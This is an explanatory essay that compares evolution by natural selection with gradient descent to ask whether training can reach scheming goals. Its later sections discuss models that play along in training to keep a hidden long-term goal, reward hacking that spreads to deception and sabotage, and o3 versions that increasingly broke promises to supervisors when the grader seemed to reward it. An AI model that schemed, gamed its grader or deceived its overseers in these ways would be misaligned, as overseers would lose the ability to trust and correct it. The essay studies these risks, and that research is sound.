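These experiments show that two searches can reach similar scores and still produce models that behave differently on other tasks. In the Qwen3 experiment, training on mathematics changed the model's output probabilities on chemistry questions far more under ES (median divergence 0.31) than under GRPO (0.01). The side effects weren't all harmful, since the ES model's chemistry accuracy rose from about 64% to 69% after training on Countdown and mathematics, before any training on chemistry. The mathematics reward did not determine the effect on chemistry, so the choice of search method influenced it.

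It is harder to say whether either method can reach a solution that the other cannot, because almost all of these experiments start from parameters that gradient descent found during pretraining. ES can train such a model with 30 copies per step, but Sarkar and colleagues used about a million to train a small language model from scratch. Results from pretrained models are therefore evidence about the region around those models, but little evidence about what random mutation and selection could find from an untrained network.

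The experiments measured test scores, output probabilities and distances between parameters, but not the models' goals. In the conciseness experiment, meaningless symbols earned as much reward as a short correct answer, and the researchers could tell them apart only by reading the output. Two models that gave the same correct answers for different reasons would be harder to tell apart. To find out whether ES and GRPO give models different goals, researchers would have to put both models in situations where those goals lead to different actions.

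## The biological argument that some traits cannot be reached step by step

The argument that small useful steps can't produce certain biological traits has four parts:

1. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps the organism at the time.
2. Some biological systems work only if all their parts are present.
3. An incomplete version of such a system is therefore useless, so selection can't build it one part at a time.
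4. The chance of all the parts appearing at once is negligible.

In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Charles Darwin wrote that his theory "would absolutely break down" if anyone could show that a complex organ existed which "numerous, successive, slight modifications" could not have formed. He knew of no such organ, and he warned that we should be very slow to conclude that there were no intermediate forms just because we know of none.

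In a 1996 book, the biochemist Michael Behe argued that living cells contain many irreducibly complex systems, which stop working if they lose any one part, and that such systems cannot evolve step by step. The best-known example is the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that bacteria use to swim. Behe allowed that such a system might evolve by an indirect route, but he thought this very unlikely for systems with many parts and concluded that an intelligent agent had designed them. Scientists overwhelmingly reject this conclusion and regard intelligent design as pseudoscience.

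### How a part becomes necessary

Many biological systems stop working if they lose one part. Their earlier versions could still have been useful, because those versions may have done a different job or had different parts.

A part may have done something else first, which biologists call exaptation. Darwin's example, in a passage that Darwin Online's *Comparison with 1869* traces through the editions of his book, was the swim bladder, an organ for floating that could turn into one for breathing. (Biologists now think that the change went the other way, from lung to swim bladder, but the principle is the same.)

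The flagellum also seems to contain a part with relatives elsewhere. *Common Evolutionary Origin for the Rotor Domain of Rotary Atpases* describes experiments on FliJ, a protein in the apparatus that exports the flagellum's components. When researchers replaced a rotary enzyme's shaft with FliJ, the protein held the enzyme together and kept it working, although FliJ didn't rotate steadily in one direction. The researchers propose that FliJ and the shaft have a common ancestor. This explains only one of the flagellum's many parts, but it suggests that the part's ancestors didn't need a complete flagellum to be useful.

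A part can also be helpful before it is necessary. Suppose a system works with part A alone, and adding part B makes it work better. Later, A changes in a way that improves the system further but makes A depend on B. Both steps improved the system, yet it now fails if either part is removed.

Other systems lose the parts that once supported them. Builders hold up the stones of an arch with a wooden frame until the last stone is in place, and then remove the frame. The finished arch collapses if it loses a stone, even though the builders placed the stones one at a time.

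Finally, a part can become necessary without ever having been an improvement. One of the best-documented cases is the V-ATPase, a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. It contains a rotating ring of protein subunits. In most organisms whose cells have a nucleus, the ring has two kinds of subunit, but in fungi it has three, and it needs all of them. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* describes how this came about:

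1. A copying error gave an ancestral fungus two copies of the gene for one subunit. Either copy could do everything the original had done.
2. One copy lost a surface that the subunit uses to attach to a neighbour. This did no harm, because the other copy still had that surface.
3. The other copy lost a different surface, which the first copy still had. The ring then needed both.

In 2012, researchers reconstructed the ancestral subunit and made it in modern yeast cells, where it could fill the positions of both its descendants. They found that one mutation in each copy was enough to reproduce the loss of a surface. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, a review of such cases, notes that the extra subunit gave the pump no new function, so the whole change may have been neutral. At least eight other duplications of this gene seem to have happened in a similar way.

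Removing parts of the ring in modern yeast would show that it is irreducibly complex, even though no step in its history required two changes at once. But the pump already worked before these changes, so they don't explain how it first arose.

Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood of vertebrates, probably evolved through both neutral and helpful steps. According to the same review, its subunits may have joined in pairs without any benefit. When two pairs then joined to make a group of four, the change helped immediately, because binding one oxygen molecule made it easier to bind the next.

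### A complete record of the steps

Biologists can rarely examine every ancestor of a complex trait. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues avoided this problem in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) by studying digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The ancestral program had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and the rest did nothing.

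Organisms received extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 elsewhere. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. The simplest functions doubled an organism's processing time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

Each population had 3,600 organisms and ran for about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's speed of reproduction.

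| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

No particular simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved in at least one population whichever one or two of them went unrewarded. But when none of them was rewarded, EQU never evolved, even though these populations tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). Fifty failures make a success rate above about 6% unlikely, though they don't prove that success was impossible. As with parities rewarded one bit at a time, rewarding partial solutions made the target much easier to reach.

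In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, each with one or more mutations. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first organism that could perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. EQU was therefore irreducibly complex in Behe's sense, yet the researchers had a record of every step that led to it. Simpler functions also needed 22 of the 35 instructions.

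The last step before EQU destroyed NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but one of them produced the mutant that could perform EQU. That mutant lost another function, AND, which had multiplied its parent's processing time by four. Because EQU multiplied processing time by 32, the mutant still received eight times as much as its parent and four times as much as its grandparent.

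To test whether EQU needed the harmful mutation or the mutation only happened to come just before a very good one, the researchers reversed it in the organism that performed EQU, and the function disappeared. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, a harmful mutation came immediately before the function appeared, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. This test covered only the last step before EQU, so earlier harmful mutations may also have been necessary in some populations.

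One objection is that the researchers arranged the rewards so that EQU would evolve. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that populations without them failed to evolve EQU, as the theory predicts. This is a good answer to the claim that selection can never build an irreducibly complex system. But the experiment doesn't show how often such stages occur in nature, or whether a particular organ had them.

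### How long it takes to cross a valley

Harmful intermediates don't always block evolution, because a few rare mutants can cross a valley even while the population's average stays where it is.

In the simplest case, an asexual population of N individuals needs two mutations, which must happen in a fixed order. Each occurs with probability μ per birth. An individual with only the first mutation has fitness 1 − δ, compared with 1 for the original type, and an individual with both has fitness 1 + s. The first mutation appears about Nμ times per generation. If each new mutant has a probability p of founding a line that eventually acquires the second mutation and takes over, the average wait is about

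1/(Nμp) generations.

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, explain how p depends on the intermediate. If the first mutation is neutral (δ = 0), most lines of mutants soon die out by chance. About one in T lasts for T generations, and by then it typically has around T members, so it has produced roughly T² individuals in total. Each has a chance μ of acquiring the second mutation, and the resulting double mutant has a chance of about s of avoiding early extinction. Success becomes likely once T²μs reaches 1, so a line needs to last about 1/√(μs) generations. The chance that it does so is

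p ≈ √(μs).

If the first mutation is harmful enough, selection usually removes the line after about 1/δ generations. A mutant then leaves about 1/δ descendants in total on average, which gives

p ≈ μs/δ.

Iwasa, Michor and Nowak had already derived a formula in 2004 that covers both cases. For small mutation rates and costs, it is approximately

p = (−δ + √(δ² + 4μs))/2.

Suppose a trait needs two mutations, which together raise fitness by 10%. The population has a million individuals, and each mutation occurs once in ten million births. Let p be the chance that a given first mutation leads to the pair spreading through the population. If the first mutation alone is neutral, p is 0.0001 and the average wait is about 100,000 generations. If it lowers fitness by 1%, p is 0.000001 and the wait is about 10 million generations. If both mutations had to occur in the same birth, the wait would be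 about a billion generations. Assuming that all the parts must appear at once therefore greatly overstates the difficulty, even when the intermediate is harmful.

A small enough drop in fitness barely lengthens the wait. If the intermediate lowers fitness by 0.005%, the wait rises from 100,000 generations to about 128,000. Selection would eventually remove such a mutation in a population this large, but the second mutation often arrives first.

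These formulas apply only if the population is large enough for the second mutation to appear while the first is still rare. In a small population, the first mutation usually has to spread by chance to the whole population before the second appears. The table uses the same mutation rates and benefit as before.

| Population size | Wait with a neutral intermediate | Wait with a 1% cost |
|---|---|---|
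| 100 | 11 million generations | 18 million generations |
| 10,000 | 10 million generations | 1 billion generations |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 generations | 10 million generations |

When the first of the two mutations is harmful, the medium-sized population takes the longest to acquire both. In a population of 100, luck can outweigh a 1% disadvantage, so the harmful mutation sometimes spreads to everyone. In the medium-sized population of 10,000, this almost never happens, and too few individuals carry the first mutation for the second to appear often among them.

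Instead of crossing a valley, a population can often improve through a single helpful mutation. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, found that when both routes are available, the probability of crossing the valley rises over some ranges of population size and falls over others.

Dividing a large population into small groups can also help. If a million individuals lived in 10,000 isolated groups of 100, the first group would cross the valley with the 1% drop in fitness after roughly 50,000 generations, and its descendants could then spread to the other groups. Real groups exchange members, which can interfere with this process, so *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* models groups that swap individuals at random.

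*Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* lists cancers, microbes and pandemic viruses among the real cases of valley crossing, in which a second mutation makes up for the harm done by a first.

### What recombination changes

In a sexual population, the two mutations can arise in different individuals and come together in their offspring. But recombination can separate them again when an individual with both mutations mates with one that has neither. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, calculated which effect is stronger.

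The answer depends mainly on r, the probability per generation that recombination separates the two genes. This probability is close to zero for neighbouring genes and 0.5 for genes on different chromosomes. The pair usually stays together long enough to spread if r is much smaller than the benefit s, but if r is much larger than s, recombination breaks up pairs faster than selection can multiply them. The crossing is usually fastest when r is about half of s.

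In one of the paper's examples, the population has 100 million individuals, and two mutations together raise fitness by 5%, but either one alone lowers it by 0.005%. Recombination at the best rate makes the wait for both mutations about 20 times shorter than in an asexual population, while recombination between genes on different chromosomes makes it about 200 times longer. Recombination makes much less difference when each mutation alone is effectively neutral.

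With more harmful intermediates, frequent recombination can make the crossing impossible in practice. Each mutation then usually occurs without the other, so it becomes beneficial on average only once the other is common. With a cost of 1% and a benefit of 10%, each mutation has to reach a frequency of around 10% by chance while selection is working to remove it. The wait grows roughly as

exp(Nδ²/s).

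For a sexual population of a million, the exponent is about 1,000, so the expected number of generations has hundreds of digits. An asexual population of the same size would cross in about 10 million generations. In this case, a larger sexual population is also less likely to cross than a smaller one, because its gene frequencies change less by chance.

### What would make a trait unreachable

Wider valleys can be much harder to cross. Suppose the asexual population of a million needs three mutations instead of two. If both intermediate stages are neutral, the average wait rises from 100,000 generations to about 3 million. If both lower fitness by 1%, the wait rises from 10 million generations to about a trillion. Each additional stage that lowers fitness by 1% makes the crossing 100,000 times slower, so a trait that needs several such stages is unreachable by that path.

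These calculations cover one path to one trait, but a population usually has many possible paths and improvements. If 100 different second mutations would each complete an improvement, the crossing becomes 100 times faster with a harmful intermediate and 10 times faster with a neutral one. Weissman and colleagues point out that biologists know very little about how many useful combinations of mutations exist, so we can't say how common valley crossing is in nature.

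Reachability therefore constrains evolution, but to show that a trait is unreachable, we would need to know what the possible intermediates did, how much they reduced fitness and how large the population was. Removing parts from the finished system doesn't provide this information, because it only tests the present system with a part missing. The system's ancestors may have had different parts or done a different job.

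## Whether the argument applies to goals learned by gradient descent

Some AI researchers worry that training could produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training to gain power for a longer-term goal of its own. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. Carlsmith also raises an objection to one way this could happen, which closely resembles the biological argument. Gradient descent moves in tiny steps, and the first steps towards scheming may not raise the reward.

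### Carlsmith's objection

An episode is the period over which training pushes a model to do well, such as a single task. Suppose a model has learned a goal that earns good but not maximum reward within each episode, and later becomes situationally aware, meaning it understands that it is in training and how training works. It could now earn more by doing whatever the trainers reward, but its goal gives it no reason to. A goal that extends beyond the episode could give it one, because a model that does what the trainers reward now might keep its goal and pursue it later. In one account of how schemers arise, SGD gives the model a long-term goal because this is the easiest way to raise its reward.

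Carlsmith discusses an example that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave in 2022. A model's goal is to get gold coins during the current episode. SGD removes the time limit, so the goal now covers all time. This "one simple change" turns the model into a schemer.

Carlsmith objects that SGD can't "hop" from one goal to another. It computes how the reward responds to tiny changes in the weights, rather than comparing two finished models and picking the one with more reward, so some tiny change in the right direction must already help. This would happen most naturally if there were a smooth series of models between the two, each gaining slightly more from scheming than the last, but it isn't clear that such a series exists. The change is harder still if SGD also has to develop the model's ability to do the extra reasoning, such as working out that good performance serves the long-term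 goal.

Carlsmith calls this a relatively strong objection but doesn't treat it as decisive. A space with billions of dimensions might contain a gradual path that nobody has thought of, and Carlsmith did not attempt a detailed analysis. The path might also matter little, because if training strongly favours one kind of model, enough training may produce it wherever the search begins. That could favour schemers, which can have simpler goals because so many different goals would motivate scheming, or it could count against them, because they spend extra effort reasoning about when to play along.

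### Long-term goals that arise for other reasons

The objection applies only to long-term goals that SGD creates because they make the model play along with training. A model could also acquire a long-term goal before it reasons about scheming, for example because its developers train it to care about distant consequences, or because it learns a goal with no time limit. Once the model understands its situation, this goal could give it a reason to play along. No step needs to earn reward for contributing to scheming, just as the ancestor of a flagellum part didn't need to help anything swim.

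Carlsmith takes this route seriously but considers the origin of the goal one of its weaker points. Curiosity or power may be useful in many episodes, but that doesn't mean training rewards a model for pursuing them after the episode ends. Developers can also create situations in which a model loses reward by pursuing such goals. A model that doesn't yet understand training will pursue them anyway, and SGD will then weaken them.

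This defence has gaps. Developers may not think of every long-term goal that fits the training data, and they may not know when the model becomes situationally aware. A model that has read much of the internet may be close to situational awareness before anyone begins to shape its goals. It could also form a long-term goal afterwards, while working out what it really wants.

Once a model plays along, the content of its goal may no longer affect its behaviour in training. A model whose goal is gold coins would earn the same reward as one whose goal is silver coins. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with noting that the goal could then "float around" under other pressures in training. In the terms used here, the model is on a plateau, where noise can move it to goals that training never rewarded. This makes more goals reachable, but it also makes scheming less attractive to a model that plays along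 to protect its present goal.

### What would make a goal unreachable

To show that SGD can't reach a goal from a given starting point, someone would have to establish three things:

- Small changes towards the goal bring no first-order gain, which means that the slope of the reward in that direction is zero or negative.
- No series of other useful changes leads to the goal by a different route.
- The goal doesn't arise as a side effect of noise, or of updates that improve something else.

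Carlsmith's objection is mainly about the lack of a first-order gain. Behe's argument about irreducibly complex systems is wrong because he underrates indirect routes. An argument about goals would have the same flaw if it covered only a gradual lengthening of the model's time horizon.

The proven limits on learning parities don't establish whether the argument applies to learned goals either, because they concern functions, not goals. If two goals produce the same behaviour in training, the reward neither pushes SGD from one to the other nor opposes the move.

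### A model with an adjustable time horizon

A version of the gold-coin example with one parameter shows how much depends on the shape of the reward. Suppose a model cares about gold coins over roughly the next h days. Training gives it a reward of 1 for each task but subtracts 0.2 if it takes a coin along the way. The model expects that leaving the coin alone will bring it many more coins t days from now. It leaves the coin with probability

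p = 1/(1 + e^((t − h)/s)),

where s describes how gradually its concern for the future fades. If s is close to zero, the model leaves the coin whenever the payoff falls within its horizon and takes it otherwise. The average reward is 0.8 + 0.2p.

The table starts the horizon at one day and follows the exact gradient with a step size of 50.

| When the model expects the payoff | s, in days | Slope of the reward at h = 1 | Steps to reach h = 90 |
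|---|---|---|---|
| Day 100 | Close to 0 | 0 | Never |
| Day 100 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻²³ | About 10²¹ |
| Day 100 | 20 | 0.00007 | About 6,000 |
| Spread evenly over days 0 to 100 | 2 | 0.0012 | About 900 |

With a sharp cutoff, the reward is the same for every horizon h below 100 days and then jumps, so SGD has no gradient to follow. A genetic algorithm that accepts ties would drift at random. If each mutation changes h by about one day and h can't fall below zero, it would need around 10,000 mutations on average to reach the jump.

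With s = 2, the reward has a slope everywhere, but at the start the slope is far too small to matter. The smoothness of neural networks is therefore not enough for SGD to make progress. With s = 20, the model occasionally leaves a coin because of a payoff well beyond its horizon, and this gives SGD a large enough slope to learn from.

The last row keeps s at 2 but spreads out the payoffs. The model might predict that some coins will come tomorrow, others next week and others after its release. Each time its horizon lengthens slightly, it leaves a few more coins, so the reward rises steadily. These intermediate rewards make the end state reachable, just as the simpler logic functions led digital organisms to EQU.

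Training on longer tasks can supply some of these intermediate rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that seeks reward over a whole episode from one that seeks the return on a single action. Where early restraint leads to more reward later in the same episode, SGD directly favors extending a model's concern from the action to the episode. It favors concern beyond the episode less directly, because a longer horizon can then raise the reward only through the model's beliefs about what will happen to it, or as a by-product of learning to plan within the episode.

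As with sparse parities, a sudden improvement doesn't show that the parameters jumped. In the third row, reward rises only from 0.801 to 0.815 during the first 90% of the steps, then reaches 0.876 in the last 10%, although h increases throughout. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports sharp stages in networks trained to act in a simple grid world. Their regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) dropped abruptly at certain points while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. The theory behind the experiment predicts that SGD moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

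The example so far gives the model only one way to gain reward, but a real network has many. Suppose the model can also form a plain habit of leaving coins alone, with a strength q that starts at 0 and can rise to 1. Its reward is then 1 − 0.2(1 − q)(1 − p), with p averaged over the spread-out payoffs. Once q reaches 1, the model never takes a coin, and a longer horizon adds no reward. If the network represents the horizon h in days, gradient descent lengthens it by only about 0.003 days before q reaches 1.

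The result reverses if the network represents h in units of 100 days. The slope for h is then 100 times as steep, and each unit of movement covers 100 times as many days. The horizon and the habit grow together, and the horizon is nearly 90 days by the time q reaches 0.9. How readily SGD removes a time limit therefore depends on how the network encodes time, which a short description such as "drop the time limit" leaves out.

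Carlsmith compares the same kinds of alternatives without numbers. Schemer-like goals are so varied that one of them is probably close to whatever goal the model already has. But the goal that training rewards is probably close too, since training has been pushing the model towards it. If a model is being trained to collect gold coins but has learned to collect round gold things, SGD could correct what it collects instead of removing the time limit on its goal.

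### How networks differ from evolving organisms

SGD adjusts every weight at each step, so it can improve two modules together when they must stay compatible. But joint changes bring no first-order gain where every slope is zero, as at the saddle point where two weights in series are both zero. The same would be true of a long horizon that is useful only if the model both cares about the future and can plan for it. If the model does neither, SGD has no slope to follow, but if it can already plan fairly well, SGD immediately strengthens its concern for the future. Joint changes therefore make a goal easier to reach when the model already has some of the abilities needed to pursue it, and help much less when it has none.

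A pretrained language model already has much of that machinery, because it has learned about planning, deception, training and power from text. For most of their history, humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on), so evolution could not make them want it by connecting an existing concept to their motives. SGD may only need to strengthen such a connection. This difference probably weakens the barrier most. However, the model also has concepts of honesty and helpfulness, which make those goals easier to reach in the same way.

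Carlsmith imagines natural selection continuing for a very long time while human technology stays at its present level. The people who come to dominate might value genetic fitness for its own sake, or something close to it, such as having many children. Or they might have long-term ideological goals and raise large families to gain influence for those goals. Carlsmith makes no firm prediction, and adds that the comparison with gradient descent would be closer if evolution selected brains directly.

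Evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a human brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Almost all of this learning is lost at death, except what culture passes on, and natural selection makes only one small adjustment to the genes each generation. SGD directly adjusts the weights that hold what the network has learned, and each step starts from the result of the last.

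This difference makes the biological argument much less relevant to learned goals. Even if small genetic steps could never produce an innate desire for some distant outcome, a person could still come to want it after reading a book. A network's weights are more like what a brain has learned than like a genome.

Reinforcement learning can't directly reinforce behaviour that the model never samples. In the second row of the table, the model starts with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²² of leaving the coin, so it would never do so in training. This strengthens the case for unreachability, but less so for schemers, because their actions in training look like good behaviour, which the model samples often. Only their reasons for those actions are unusual. If the model has to write out its reasoning before it can act on a long-term goal, that reasoning must appear in some sample before training can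 reinforce it. If the goal can affect its actions without being written down, SGD could strengthen the goal by reinforcing ordinary good answers.

The biological argument requires a list of parts, and it's not clear what the parts of a learned goal are. A natural candidate is the circuit, a group of weights that together carry out some computation. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to treat circuits as units of selection under gradient descent, but ended up arguing that the hard problem is to say where one circuit stops and another begins, and that different answers lead to very different predictions. Until someone can identify the parts, it is difficult to test the claim that a goal needs several of them at once.

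### The dispute over the evolution analogy

People usually compare gradient descent with evolution to support the pessimistic conclusion that training an AI for one goal might produce a system that pursues another. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people use contraception and care about many things besides their genes. Irreducible complexity would instead support the optimistic conclusion that gradient descent cannot reach some dangerous goals.

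*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, presents the case for and against the pessimistic version of the argument. Its pessimist, Doomimir, accepts that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect the lesson. He argues that evolution is our only example of an optimization process that produced general intelligence, and that the motives of the intelligent beings it produced don't resemble the criterion that selected them.

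His opponent, Simplicia, replies that evolution gave very sparse feedback. Selection depended only on which genes spread, so it favoured whatever drives achieved that in the ancestral environment. AI developers, by contrast, can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want. Simplicia also points to selective breeding, which has produced loyal dogs and productive livestock. Doomimir answers with cases where breeding went wrong. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae instead of having fewer young, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia agrees that these results would surprise a careless breeder, but thinks a careful one could learn to predict them.

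Both characters are arguing about which of many reachable goals training will select, and neither relies on fitness valleys. The hens became aggressive because aggression was an easy way to win, and no barrier kept them from becoming better layers. Simplicia's one claim about reachability is that breeding is too slow to assemble new traits, so it works only with those already present in the wild population. Gradient descent can train a language model from random weights. If that comparison is fair, gradient descent can reach more than breeding in a realistic amount of time, and a limit on what breeders can achieve would not apply to it.

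Gradient descent and evolution correspond mathematically when steps are small, which supports a modest use of the analogy. If both follow the same gradient, both can produce a system that achieves something without wanting it, because the score depends on what the system does. Evolution is then a reasonable first guide for someone who knows nothing more specific. But evidence about actual networks should quickly replace it, especially on questions about noise, starting points and training data, where the correspondence is weakest.

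Pope argues that evolution shouldn't serve even as a starting point for reasoning about AI. Pope's main target is the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities that methods of controlling AI wouldn't keep up with. Human abilities jumped when culture began to preserve some of the learning that had previously been lost at death. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps and then delete the learner, so the same jump can't happen for the same reason. Pope concludes that when we know what caused something in evolution, and that cause is absent from AI training, the example is not evidence about AI.

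This reasoning applies equally to the optimistic analogy, so anyone who rejects evolution as evidence that AI will acquire bad goals can't use it as evidence that AI won't. Mutation rates and population sizes determine whether organisms can cross a fitness valley, but we can't infer from them whether the reward slopes upwards between two goals in a language model.

Another response is to replace natural selection with selective breeding. Breeders choose the environment and decide which animals reproduce, much as developers choose the training data and the reward. The comparison explains why a trained system might adapt to the particular situations it was trained on instead of pursuing reward everywhere. But breeders must wait for useful variation, while gradient descent computes a direction of change for every weight. Learning within a brain is closer to gradient descent in that respect,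 but nobody chooses the brain's built-in rewards. The breeding analogy is therefore more useful for thinking about how developers steer training than for deciding which goals they could accidentally reach.

### Evidence from training

No published experiment described here tracks a model as it acquires a goal that extends beyond the episode. The evidence is better on a related motive, the tendency to do whatever the grader (the process that scores a model's outputs) seems to reward.

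*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning. A model whose goal is to help its user and one whose goal is a high score behave identically when the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. They used documents because a model that is told the grader's preference in its instructions may recognise the test and not believe what it was told.

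Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing two versions can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden. The researchers also tested several points in the run on harmless coding-style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, so the models had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The strength of the trend varied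 between evaluations, and an average can hide sudden changes in individual ones.

This looks like a motive that SGD strengthened over many steps, each with some benefit. A model that attends slightly more to how its work will be scored can get slightly more reward, so the first-order gain that Carlsmith asks for is easy to find. The result is therefore compatible with the objection, which concerns goals without such a gain. Højmark and colleagues also note that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and only the second could be a schemer. The o3 run had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

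The effect may also depend on the model or its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a training-course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so the result doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the change.

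In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December, van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They want to replace qualitative arguments about such pressures with quantities that researchers can test. The policy gradient gives the simplest example of such a quantity. If a trait appears in a share p of outputs, and those outputs earn A more reward on average than the others, the slope given earlier for a right answer becomes

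p(1 − p)A.

Since p(1 − p) is the variance of the trait, this is the breeder's equation again, with variance multiplied by the advantage. While the trait is rare, its share grows in proportion to p², so a trait in 1% of outputs gains 100 times as much per step as an equally useful one in 0.1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to illustrate how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome. When two goals are both reachable in principle, training would usually produce the one that pretraining made more common.

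A rare motive can overtake common ones if many kinds of task reinforce it. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely for this reason. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start from a lower probability and come to dominate if training is diverse enough. The minimum starting probability falls in a nearly straight line as diversity increases, when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

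A simplified calculation gives a similar boundary. Suppose each environment has its own useful skill, which starts in 1% of outputs, while reasoning about the grader starts in 0.001%. The two are equally useful, but an update to a skill helps in only one environment, while an update to reasoning about the grader helps in all of them. The time a trait takes to become common is inversely proportional to its starting share and to how often updates reinforce it, so with more than 1,000 environments, reasoning about the grader becomes common first. This result assumes that reasoning about the grader transfers completely between environments, and useful abilities can transfer too. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, arithmetic probably generalises well without being reward-seeking.

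Neither calculation favours a motive that never changes what the model does in training. Its advantage A is zero, so it can spread only by noise or as a side effect of other updates. Experiments on reward hacking show that such side effects occur. According to Højmark and colleagues, 2025 studies by MacDiarmid and colleagues and others found that training models on overt reward hacking made them misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

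*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) lists deception, cyberattacks and research sabotage among the behaviours to which reward hacking might generalise. Good behaviour can generalise in the same way. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training scenarios did not cover.

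Training rewarded none of these wider behaviours directly, so a proof that small steps towards some form of misbehaviour earn no reward would not show that a model can't acquire it. But a model can deceive someone or sabotage a task without having any goal beyond the episode, so these experiments don't show that scheming can arise this way. They also begin with pretrained models, whose training data already included a great deal of text about deception.

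In an experiment, Hu and colleagues confined the training updates from detected reward hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they then removed. This could prevent even hacks that their monitor missed, which suggests that detected and undetected hacks relied partly on the same parameters. They tested only small models and simple monitors.
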